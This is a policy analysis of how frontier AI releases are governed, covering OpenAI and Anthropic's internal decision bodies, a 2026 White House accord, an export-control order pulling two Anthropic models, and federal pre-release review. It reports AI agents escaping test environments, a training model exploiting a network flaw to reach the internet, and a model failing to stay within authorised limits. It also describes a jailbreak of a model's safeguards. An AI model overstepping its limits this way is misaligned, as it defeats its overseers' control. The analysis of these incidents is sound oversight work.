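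For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for going ahead, redacted where it considers necessary. It records the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning internally, and employees can ask for a summary. It does not promise to publish the group's recommendation, so the public may never learn of it if the chief executive overrules the group.

### How Anthropic decides

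Anthropic relies less on fixed test scores and more on written argument. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the models it has released and some that it uses only internally. It must also publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

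Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models it covers. Anthropic appointed co-founder Jared Kaplan to the officer's role in 2024. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, receive the report and the decision afterwards.

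When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it described five trustees who have no financial stake in the company, choose their own successors and can eventually appoint a majority of the board. The Trust therefore has indirect influence over a launch, since the directors it appoints can replace the chief executive. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. In April 2026 the Trust gained the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log (2026).

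The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report in advance only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models are already dangerous. Requiring extra approval here is sensible, because executives under competitive pressure will find that argument attractive. Outside review is compulsory if the Trust requests it, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed information that a safety researcher would need. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls "highly capable" a very high bar. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research is dramatically accelerating AI progress.

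### Who can stop a release

| Body | Size | Who appoints and removes members | Can it stop a release? | What must the company publish? | Can a public authority enforce its powers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Advisory Group | No fixed number | The chief executive or his delegate | No, it recommends | Test results and reasons for major releases, but not the group's advice | No |
| OpenAI Safety and Security Committee | Four members in 2024 | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Yes | No regular account of its decisions | Partly, through the terms of the 2025 restructuring |
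| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Two people | The board appoints the chief executive; the officer is an employee | Yes | Risk Reports, with redactions | No |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Five by design | The trustees choose their successors | Only when its approval is compulsory; otherwise through the board | No regular account of its advice | No; the company and some large shareholders can |

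OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest public backing of the four. Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* lists its members when it became an independent board committee in 2024: Zico Kolter, the chair and a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. In a statement before the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety, a power that rested at the time on the company's own rules.

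It gained outside support in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. A charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have gone to court to block the change. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California let it proceed on several conditions:

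- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the Foundation. It can require safeguards, and can even halt a release that the company's own thresholds would allow.
- Kolter, the committee's chair, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. He can attend the company board's meetings as an observer.
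- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release without showing that anybody broke a rule, which is an unusually broad power for a board committee. The attorneys general can protect the committee's right to act, but they gained no power to approve models and cannot easily make a reluctant committee use its veto. Nearly all the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, so largely the same people were running the company and checking it.

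California's attorney general can also seek up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to follow the safety framework it publishes under the state's SB 53. OpenAI meets this requirement with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. In it, the company promises not to release a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, but the company decides what is acceptable. For details of who decides, it refers readers to its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in a separate document and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The attorney general would therefore have an easier case against a company that ignored its published framework than against one that followed a lenient framework.

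Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published similar frameworks with less detail about who decides. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 version, a corporate governance body must find the case for safety adequate before the company makes a model above certain capability levels generally available. Meta's February 2025 framework, since updated, gave the decision to a review team led by senior executives, who were to withhold a model that reached a high-risk threshold. In August 2025 xAI set numerical conditions for release, including that a model should lie in fewer than half of the cases on an honesty test. None of the three has a counterpart to Anthropic's Trust. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and xAI is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, so a safety committee at either company would find it hard to resist the chief executive for long.

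### What the companies decided in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing security flaws. Fortune (2026) reports that the members included banks and that Anthropic added another 150 organisations on 2 June.

The main worry about Mythos was its skill at hacking, but the Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyber capability. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Anthropic's executives therefore made the company's most prominent decision to withhold a model at their own discretion, not because of a threshold. The policy gives the final say to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board's and the Trust's views on Mythos are not publicly known. The executives could also have chosen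 to release Mythos in April, and the policy would not have stopped them on cyber grounds.

OpenAI does have a cyber threshold. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026), OpenAI found in June that the strongest GPT-5.6 model could identify security flaws but could not complete a full attack on its own. By August the company had a more capable model, Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

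Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI should stop developing a Critical model until it has specified strong enough safeguards. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. It could defend this because its assessment was preliminary, but this means much depends on when executives declare that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, first to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

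OpenAI had also begun to rewrite the Preparedness Framework, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August. The company was changing the framework in the same weeks that it was applying it to its first Critical model. It may have had good technical reasons, since much of the framework dated from 2023, but no outside body had to approve the changes.

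OpenAI runs Daybreak, a programme that offers approved security specialists more of its models' cyber capabilities. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to company policies, OpenAI announced an expansion on 10 August under the title "Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows". Daybreak fits the "trust-based access" part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which the company can treat careful selection of users as a safeguard in itself. Identity checks and special terms of use support its case for doing so. The framework has no procedure for weighing the commercial advantage that approved firms gain.

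OpenAI stopped some of its training twice after AI agents escaped their test environments. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for models it was preparing to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president for research and safety, who said staff could not continue the affected work until it met the new requirements. She and Jakob Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained the decision to reporters, but OpenAI has not published a record of who made it.

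On 20 September a model in training exploited a mistake in OpenAI's network settings to gain limited internet access. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days. The company has since described a "control room" from which it can stop further output from its research models within 35 seconds.

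Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirmed that the company was holding the model back to meet its safety standards. It added that such decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. This does not show whether the committee used its power to halt a release, backed an executive decision or learned of it later. OpenAI missed a good opportunity to show the public how the committee works.

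These decisions count in the companies' favour, because no law required OpenAI to shelve a finished model or Anthropic to give up general sales of Mythos, and both had strong commercial reasons to go ahead. Generalising from them is still risky, since companies have more reason to announce their restraint than to disclose that they overruled a warning. OpenAI's pauses also came after its agents had reached outside systems, so they are better evidence of how the company reacts to incidents than of how well it prevents them.

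### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including its ability to hack or to help with biological and chemical weapons.
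2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An external auditor or evaluator that checks the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it sets no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance and doesn't specify what auditors must test. The four layers also concern the quality of a company's controls more than its release decisions. A board committee could receive every report the accord calls for without having the right to stop a launch.

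The administration later added dates. CNA (2026) carried a Reuters report on a White House meeting with the companies on 3 December, after which the White House listed these milestones:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

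The dates make it easier to see whether a company has done anything. Journalists can ask in January whether it has hired an auditor. Judging the auditor's work will be harder, since the companies choose the auditors and no common standard exists yet. The companies also say only that they "will aim" to hold the board review by the end of January.

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments on testing and transparency from leading developers, and their record gives some reason for caution. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked sixteen signatories whether they would keep their commitments, and only some explicitly said yes. It also found evidence that the commitments had encouraged companies to report on their progress, though it was unclear how much of the underlying work they would have done anyway. In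 the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, republished from the Associated Press, Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, says that self-regulation has consistently failed. She adds that the new accord lacks even the specific guidance on testing in the Biden commitments.

### Should companies judge their own models?

Defenders of company control first point to developers' technical knowledge. A developer's staff have worked with a model for months before anyone else sees it, and National Law Review warns that detailed government rules could quickly become obsolete. This is a good reason to have companies run the tests and explain the results, but Tucker's objection that expertise alone does not justify handing over the decision also applies here. Expertise also did not protect Boeing's employees from pressure at work.

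Speed is a better argument for letting companies stop a model than for letting them release one. When an agent escapes its test environment, somebody must be able to shut it down within seconds, without waiting for a committee. A launch is rarely that urgent. David Robinson, who recently left a senior post on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". An outside body that took a year over each model would be useless at that pace. But a company could keep an unrestricted right to pause a model immediately while needing outside agreement to release its most dangerous ones.

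Liability gives some reason to let companies decide on releases that risk ordinary harms. A company that expects to pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to be careful, and it seems fair that whoever pays should decide. This argument is much weaker for the disasters that OpenAI's framework addresses, because few companies could pay hundreds of billions of dollars in compensation and no payment would undo thousands of deaths. The law is also unsettled. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the administration's Super Intelligence Force is still considering whether and how existing liability laws can reach AI companies.

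The main objection is that a company profits from the release it is judging. Its executives choose the thresholds, appoint the experts who apply them and decide whether to follow the advice. Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, told the Associated Press that even internal evaluation teams and hired outsiders can come under undue pressure. Researchers cited in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the outside assessors OpenAI has begun to embed have narrower access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

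Employees are another possible check, because they see what outsiders cannot. Anthropic shares its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 of its staff, accepts anonymous complaints and promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to suppress safety concerns. OpenAI also has a procedure for raising concerns. It is unclear how far staff trust such procedures. In October three OpenAI researchers announced that the company had fired them and wrote that fear and unclear rules were holding back safety work. OpenAI responded that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information.

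### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is the clearest example of a company revising a promise that had become inconvenient. It had previously committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* did let it temporarily use other measures to reduce the risk to an acceptable level if it could not introduce the required safeguards immediately.

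Version 3 of the policy removed that unconditional duty. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic now promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. It has not promised to delay if a competitor with weak safety measures is close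 behind.

That is also when a promise would be most useful to the public and most expensive for the company. The change is an example of the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. Anthropic may be right that a lone pause would achieve little. Dropping a pledge early may also be more honest than keeping it on paper and breaking it later. About a month after the change, Anthropic restricted Mythos though no pledge required it to, and it has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Still, outsiders can hold a company to a duty to pause, which they cannot do if it is merely free to pause.

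Both companies accept that they should not make such decisions alone. Anthropic writes in the same policy that having third parties judge every frontier developer's case is probably the best way to apply its safety recommendations across the industry. In September, OpenAI wrote that any move to AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement must depend on "informed democratic choices" (Business Today, *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*). Neither company's procedure yet gives an elected body a vote on a release.

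## The export-control order that withdrew two models in June 2026

Congress also had no vote in June 2026, when the US government overrode Anthropic's decision to release two models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the company a letter late on a Friday afternoon, and within hours customers everywhere lost access to both models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of US export controls to restrict a particular frontier model. The order stayed in force for eighteen days, and no court ruled on it.

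### From launch to restoration

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was open to everybody and had automated filters, called classifiers, that blocked requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was given only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before launch and received its approval.

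*Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, in the newsletter keepingpacenews, reports that on the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told senior officials its researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm the next day. It required a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everybody, including Americans.

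Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. It exempted the organisations on an attached list from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The controls on both models ended on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", and Anthropic confirmed this the same day.

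| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Any foreign national needs a licence; Anthropic disables the model for everyone | The same |
| 26 June | Listed organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff no longer need one | No change; the model stays offline |
| 30 June | Nobody needs a licence | Nobody needs a licence; access returns worldwide on 1 July |

As a concession, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks more than 99 percent of attempts to use the technique Amazon found. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and the older model Opus 4.8 answers those instead. In a (second) set of concessions, the company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about misuse, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry standard. Anthropic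 presents these promises as its own commitments and proposals, but the letter of 26 June mentioned a commitment to work with the government on future standards and releases just before it granted the exemption.

The government's influence over Mythos 5 continued after the order ended. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer the model abroad, but it said it was still coordinating with officials on which other Glasswing partners could have it. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", which is hard to reconcile with the White House's later insistence that the administration does not approve private companies' releases.

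### How an is-informed letter works

US export law covers many civilian technologies that also have military uses. A company normally checks the published regulations for its product and destination to find out whether it needs a licence. An is-informed letter from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds a requirement for one company, which must get a licence for the exports described or stop exporting. Lutnick's letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience.

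According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The government does not publish the letters, but it often issues public rules afterward. A private letter makes some sense when officials want to stop one shipment quickly, since an announcement might prompt the buyer to hurry. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, covering every foreigner in the world and a product already on general sale.

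Lutnick cited two legal grounds, and each has a gap. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the commerce secretary impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the text on LegalFix expressly mentions informing a person that an export needs a licence. But it applies to technologies "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which calls for a regular process involving the defence, energy and state departments, and for a period of public comment. Neither the government nor Anthropic has pointed to any occasion when officials put Fable 5 or Mythos 5 through that process.

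The second ground, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, has no such requirement. The text published by BIS allows the bureau to inform a company "individually by specific notice" that certain exports need a licence. But the section is about military intelligence and names countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, given what the models can reportedly do. The paper also says it is unprecedented to use these grounds for a requirement that covers every foreigner regardless of country. The government could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer would probably register under a false name. That would justify strict identity checks, but it is a weaker reason to cut off foreign users such as a Canadian hospital.

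### Is using a model an export?

When somebody in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, a server sends back an answer, but the model's weights stay on the server. For the order to cover ordinary customers, the government had to treat this exchange as an export of the model.

BIS had long taken the opposite view of comparable services. According to Mayer Brown, it said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they receive neither the underlying technology nor the source code. Those opinions were still on its website when the order came. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June. It suggests that its supporters thought BIS lacked this power, though legislators sometimes pass a law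 only to remove doubt.

The order also covered foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner there as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who only reads a model's answers has not received the model. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

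The deemed-export rule's exclusion of object code weakens the government's best counterargument, which is that access to a model resembles a transfer if enough answers can pass on the model's abilities. Competitors can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The rule excludes object code even though people can also extract a program's secrets from it with enough effort.

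*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers another legal argument for the order. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might itself be technology. On this view, the government would be controlling dangerous answers, and it could justify a complete ban only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate them from harmless ones. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible for that reason, but the argument depends on the disputed technical facts. Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick's letter did not rely on this theory, because it restricted the models themselves and identified no particular kind of answer.

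The law applies most clearly to the weights, and therefore to Anthropic's foreign employees who could work with them directly. The letter of 26 June exempted these employees for Mythos 5, while ordinary users of Fable 5 still had no access. The government thus relaxed the part of its order with the strongest legal basis and kept a part with a much weaker one.

### What shielded the order

The public learned of the order from Anthropic. Reuters saw a copy of the letter on 15 June and Bloomberg published one the next day. The letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), it did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal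 evidence.

Lutnick did not need any other department's agreement to impose the licence requirement. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July that the state, defence and energy departments review licence applications but do not have to sign off on is-informed letters (S&P Global, 2026). His account also makes the first legal ground look weaker, since the process in section 4817 is supposed to involve those same departments.

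The order's strongest protection came from Congress. The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires federal agencies to consult the public before they make a rule, provides for hearings in some individual cases, and lets courts overturn decisions that are arbitrary or lack evidence. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), section 4821 of title 50, exempts the government's work under the 2018 export act from nearly all of this, with two exceptions that concern penalties. A company that thinks an order is baseless may therefore have to break it and face a fine before it has a right to a formal hearing.

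This exemption is much older than frontier AI and was already in the Export Administration Act of 1979. The reasoning is easy to follow for a shipment of machine parts to a hostile country, when officials may have to act quickly on secret intelligence and few other people are affected. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5. Congress never considered whether the exemption should apply to a decision affecting that many people, because export controls had never been used to make one.

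The exemption does not remove the comment period that section 4817 itself requires. House members Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two from each party, raised this in a letter of 18 June, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*. In twelve questions, they asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public process, what evidence he had, whether other companies' models could do the same things, and who would decide when to restore access. They offered to hear the answers in a classified meeting, but had no power to suspend the order in the meantime.

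At the July hearing, members of both parties criticised the bureau's approach. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. The bureau had requested an increase from $122 million to $301 million, which gave Congress some leverage. But the order had already ended after eighteen days, and budget decisions are a slow and imprecise way to influence such a short order.

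Congress and the public had little influence on the order, but one large company had influenced it from the start. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called the White House, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny them. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation. Even if he is right, Amazon reached senior officials within three days of the launch, while customers who depended on Fable 5 had no comparable chance to make their case.

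### The Legion lawsuit

Courts can still hear some claims despite the exemption. A company can argue that an official used powers Congress never granted, or that an order violates the Constitution, for example its protection of free speech. It is much harder for a company to challenge an order on the grounds that the official misjudged the evidence.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) describes the company's claim to a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform. The company asked the court to strike down the order, arguing mainly that it went beyond the 2018 export act. It also argued that the model and its answers are "informational materials", whose free movement is protected by an emergency-powers law. The second argument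 looks weaker, since Harvard Law Review notes that the export act contains no such protection.

Anthropic was not a party to the case. When reporters asked about it, the company referred them to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly, according to Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*. Its caution is understandable, since a lawsuit could have taken months, while negotiating with the person who had issued the order might restore the models within days.

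Legion dropped the case after access returned, its lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The court never decided whether using a model is an export. Diana Shutzer, one of the lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

A government can avoid an unwelcome precedent by lifting a restriction before a judge rules on it. While an appeal was under way in an earlier dispute over defence exports, the State Department decided to stop refusing a company's licence applications. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed the appeal as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide, and set aside the lower court's judgment. There is no evidence that Lutnick lifted the order because of Legion's lawsuit, filed only a week earlier, but an order that lasts such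 a short time is very difficult to test in court.

### Was the danger urgent?

The government's case starts with what Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic itself says it finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with filters. If somebody could switch those filters off, every day Fable 5 stayed online would give attackers more time with a very capable hacking tool.

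David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a "jailbreak", a way of bypassing the safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or take the model down, he said, and the company refused. Sacks compared what the jailbreak made possible to a working "cyber weapon" and presented the export order as a last resort. Kessler told the House that the government independently assesses frontier models through the testing centre CAISI.

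Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. On 12 June it said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read code and fix the flaws, and had revealed a few minor weaknesses already known to experts. It later acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but said every model it tested could reproduce that demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order did little to keep this capability from foreign intelligence services.

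More than 80 security executives and experts, including some from companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Two security arguments support Anthropic's side. The Cato Institute reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, said information of the kind Fable 5 had produced helps defenders far more than attackers. The order also took Mythos 5 away for two weeks from the Glasswing partners, who were using it to find flaws before criminals did.

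These arguments are limited because Anthropic ran the comparison tests itself and had much to gain from the result, and because Amazon's report is not public. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That would be awkward for Kessler, who had cited CAISI to explain the government's assessment, but this is also Anthropic's own account, and the researchers may have reached their view after the order.

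Part of the disagreement is about how serious a jailbreak must be before anybody acts. Nearly every safeguard has some weakness, so Anthropic warned that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. It has since proposed scoring a jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what attackers can already do with other tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
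- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people could find it

Anthropic's evidence implies that the Amazon technique scores close to zero on the first point, while Sacks's description implies a high score. Publishing the test results could have narrowed this gap, at least for security experts. Showing the results privately to the four representatives who had offered to meet in secret could also have narrowed it.

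Given that no evidence has been published, the case for the shutdown on 12 June is stronger than the case for prolonging it. Officials had a warning from a credible source about a model with dangerous abilities, and they could reverse the shutdown of a hosted model if they turned out to be wrong, so a short emergency stop was reasonable. But by 15 June the government had the company's engineers in its building and could have tested the rival models too, yet Fable 5 stayed offline for another fortnight.

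### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Many observers doubted that cyber risk fully explained the order, because Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which put it on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein calls the designation legally dubious, and in late June Anthropic was fighting it in separate federal cases in Washington and California.

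Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. The Cato Institute's article argues that like cases should be treated alike, so if the government was really concerned about those abilities, it should have sent letters to other laboratories as well.

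Other facts make it less likely that the order was part of a campaign to punish Anthropic. The complaint came from Amazon, which had invested heavily in Anthropic. Lutnick held regular calls with Anthropic and ended the order in under three weeks. Later that month, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models. However, that was a private request before launch, while Anthropic received an order after launch, with a threat of criminal penalties.

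This evidence doesn't settle the motive, but it does show a practical drawback of the exemption from administrative procedure. Ordinarily, a company can ask a court to examine the record behind a decision and can argue that the official reason was a pretext. Such a review might have allowed the government to clear itself of the suspicion. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the eventual settlement a "fragile truce".

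### The power Anthropic wanted government to have

Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay proposing that the government should be able to block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic repeated that the government should have this power, but wanted a statute to set out a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

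The company has an obvious interest in this proposal. With clear rules, it would know in advance what it must do, and equal rules would bind its competitors. The rules would also protect its investment in the way Majone describes for other regulated industries. That interest doesn't make the proposal unsound, and the proposal would also have helped people who wanted Fable 5 off the market. These opponents had no more access to the evidence than the model's customers did, and no way to object when Lutnick allowed it back.

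Kessler was less keen on new law. He expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases, but told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Asked what would make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary review, he said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In the letter of 30 June, Commerce withdrew the controls but did not give up its claim that it may impose them.

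The Remote Access Security Act could settle much of the legal argument in the bureau's favour if the Senate passes it. According to Mayer Brown, the bill would authorise control of remote access, the power Lutnick assumed he already had. Anthropic's other conditions, such as published standards and an outside assessment, would still need separate legislation. Without that legislation, the exemption in section 4821 would also cover the new power.

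## Federal review of unreleased models and its secrecy

On 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The order relies on cooperation instead of licences. Officials finished the rules for these reviews about two months later. They gave large AI companies a preview of the rules but refused to publish them.

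### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the federal cybersecurity agency and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, 60 days to set up the review. It has four parts:

1. **Benchmark.** Officials develop a classified set of tests that measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. **Designation.** The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model they are still building meets it.
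3. **Access.** The developer lets the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to give the model to other trusted partners.
4. **Partners.** The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that get early access.

The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, which may be long before the public does. The order doesn't limit the time between the two, so a model could stay with selected companies for a year without violating the order. It also gives few criteria for choosing partners. They should promote "secure innovation" and strengthen critical infrastructure, and another section mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need access.

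The benchmark concerns only cyber capability. Being able to help somebody make a biological weapon would not by itself make a model a covered model, even if the model had crossed OpenAI's own threshold for biology.

The law firm Ropes & Gray considers the choice of the NSA significant because it gives an intelligence agency the lead role in evaluating commercial products. The firm warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross a classified threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria, though it usually can on federal standards. Foreign developers may also hesitate to give an unreleased model to a US intelligence agency.

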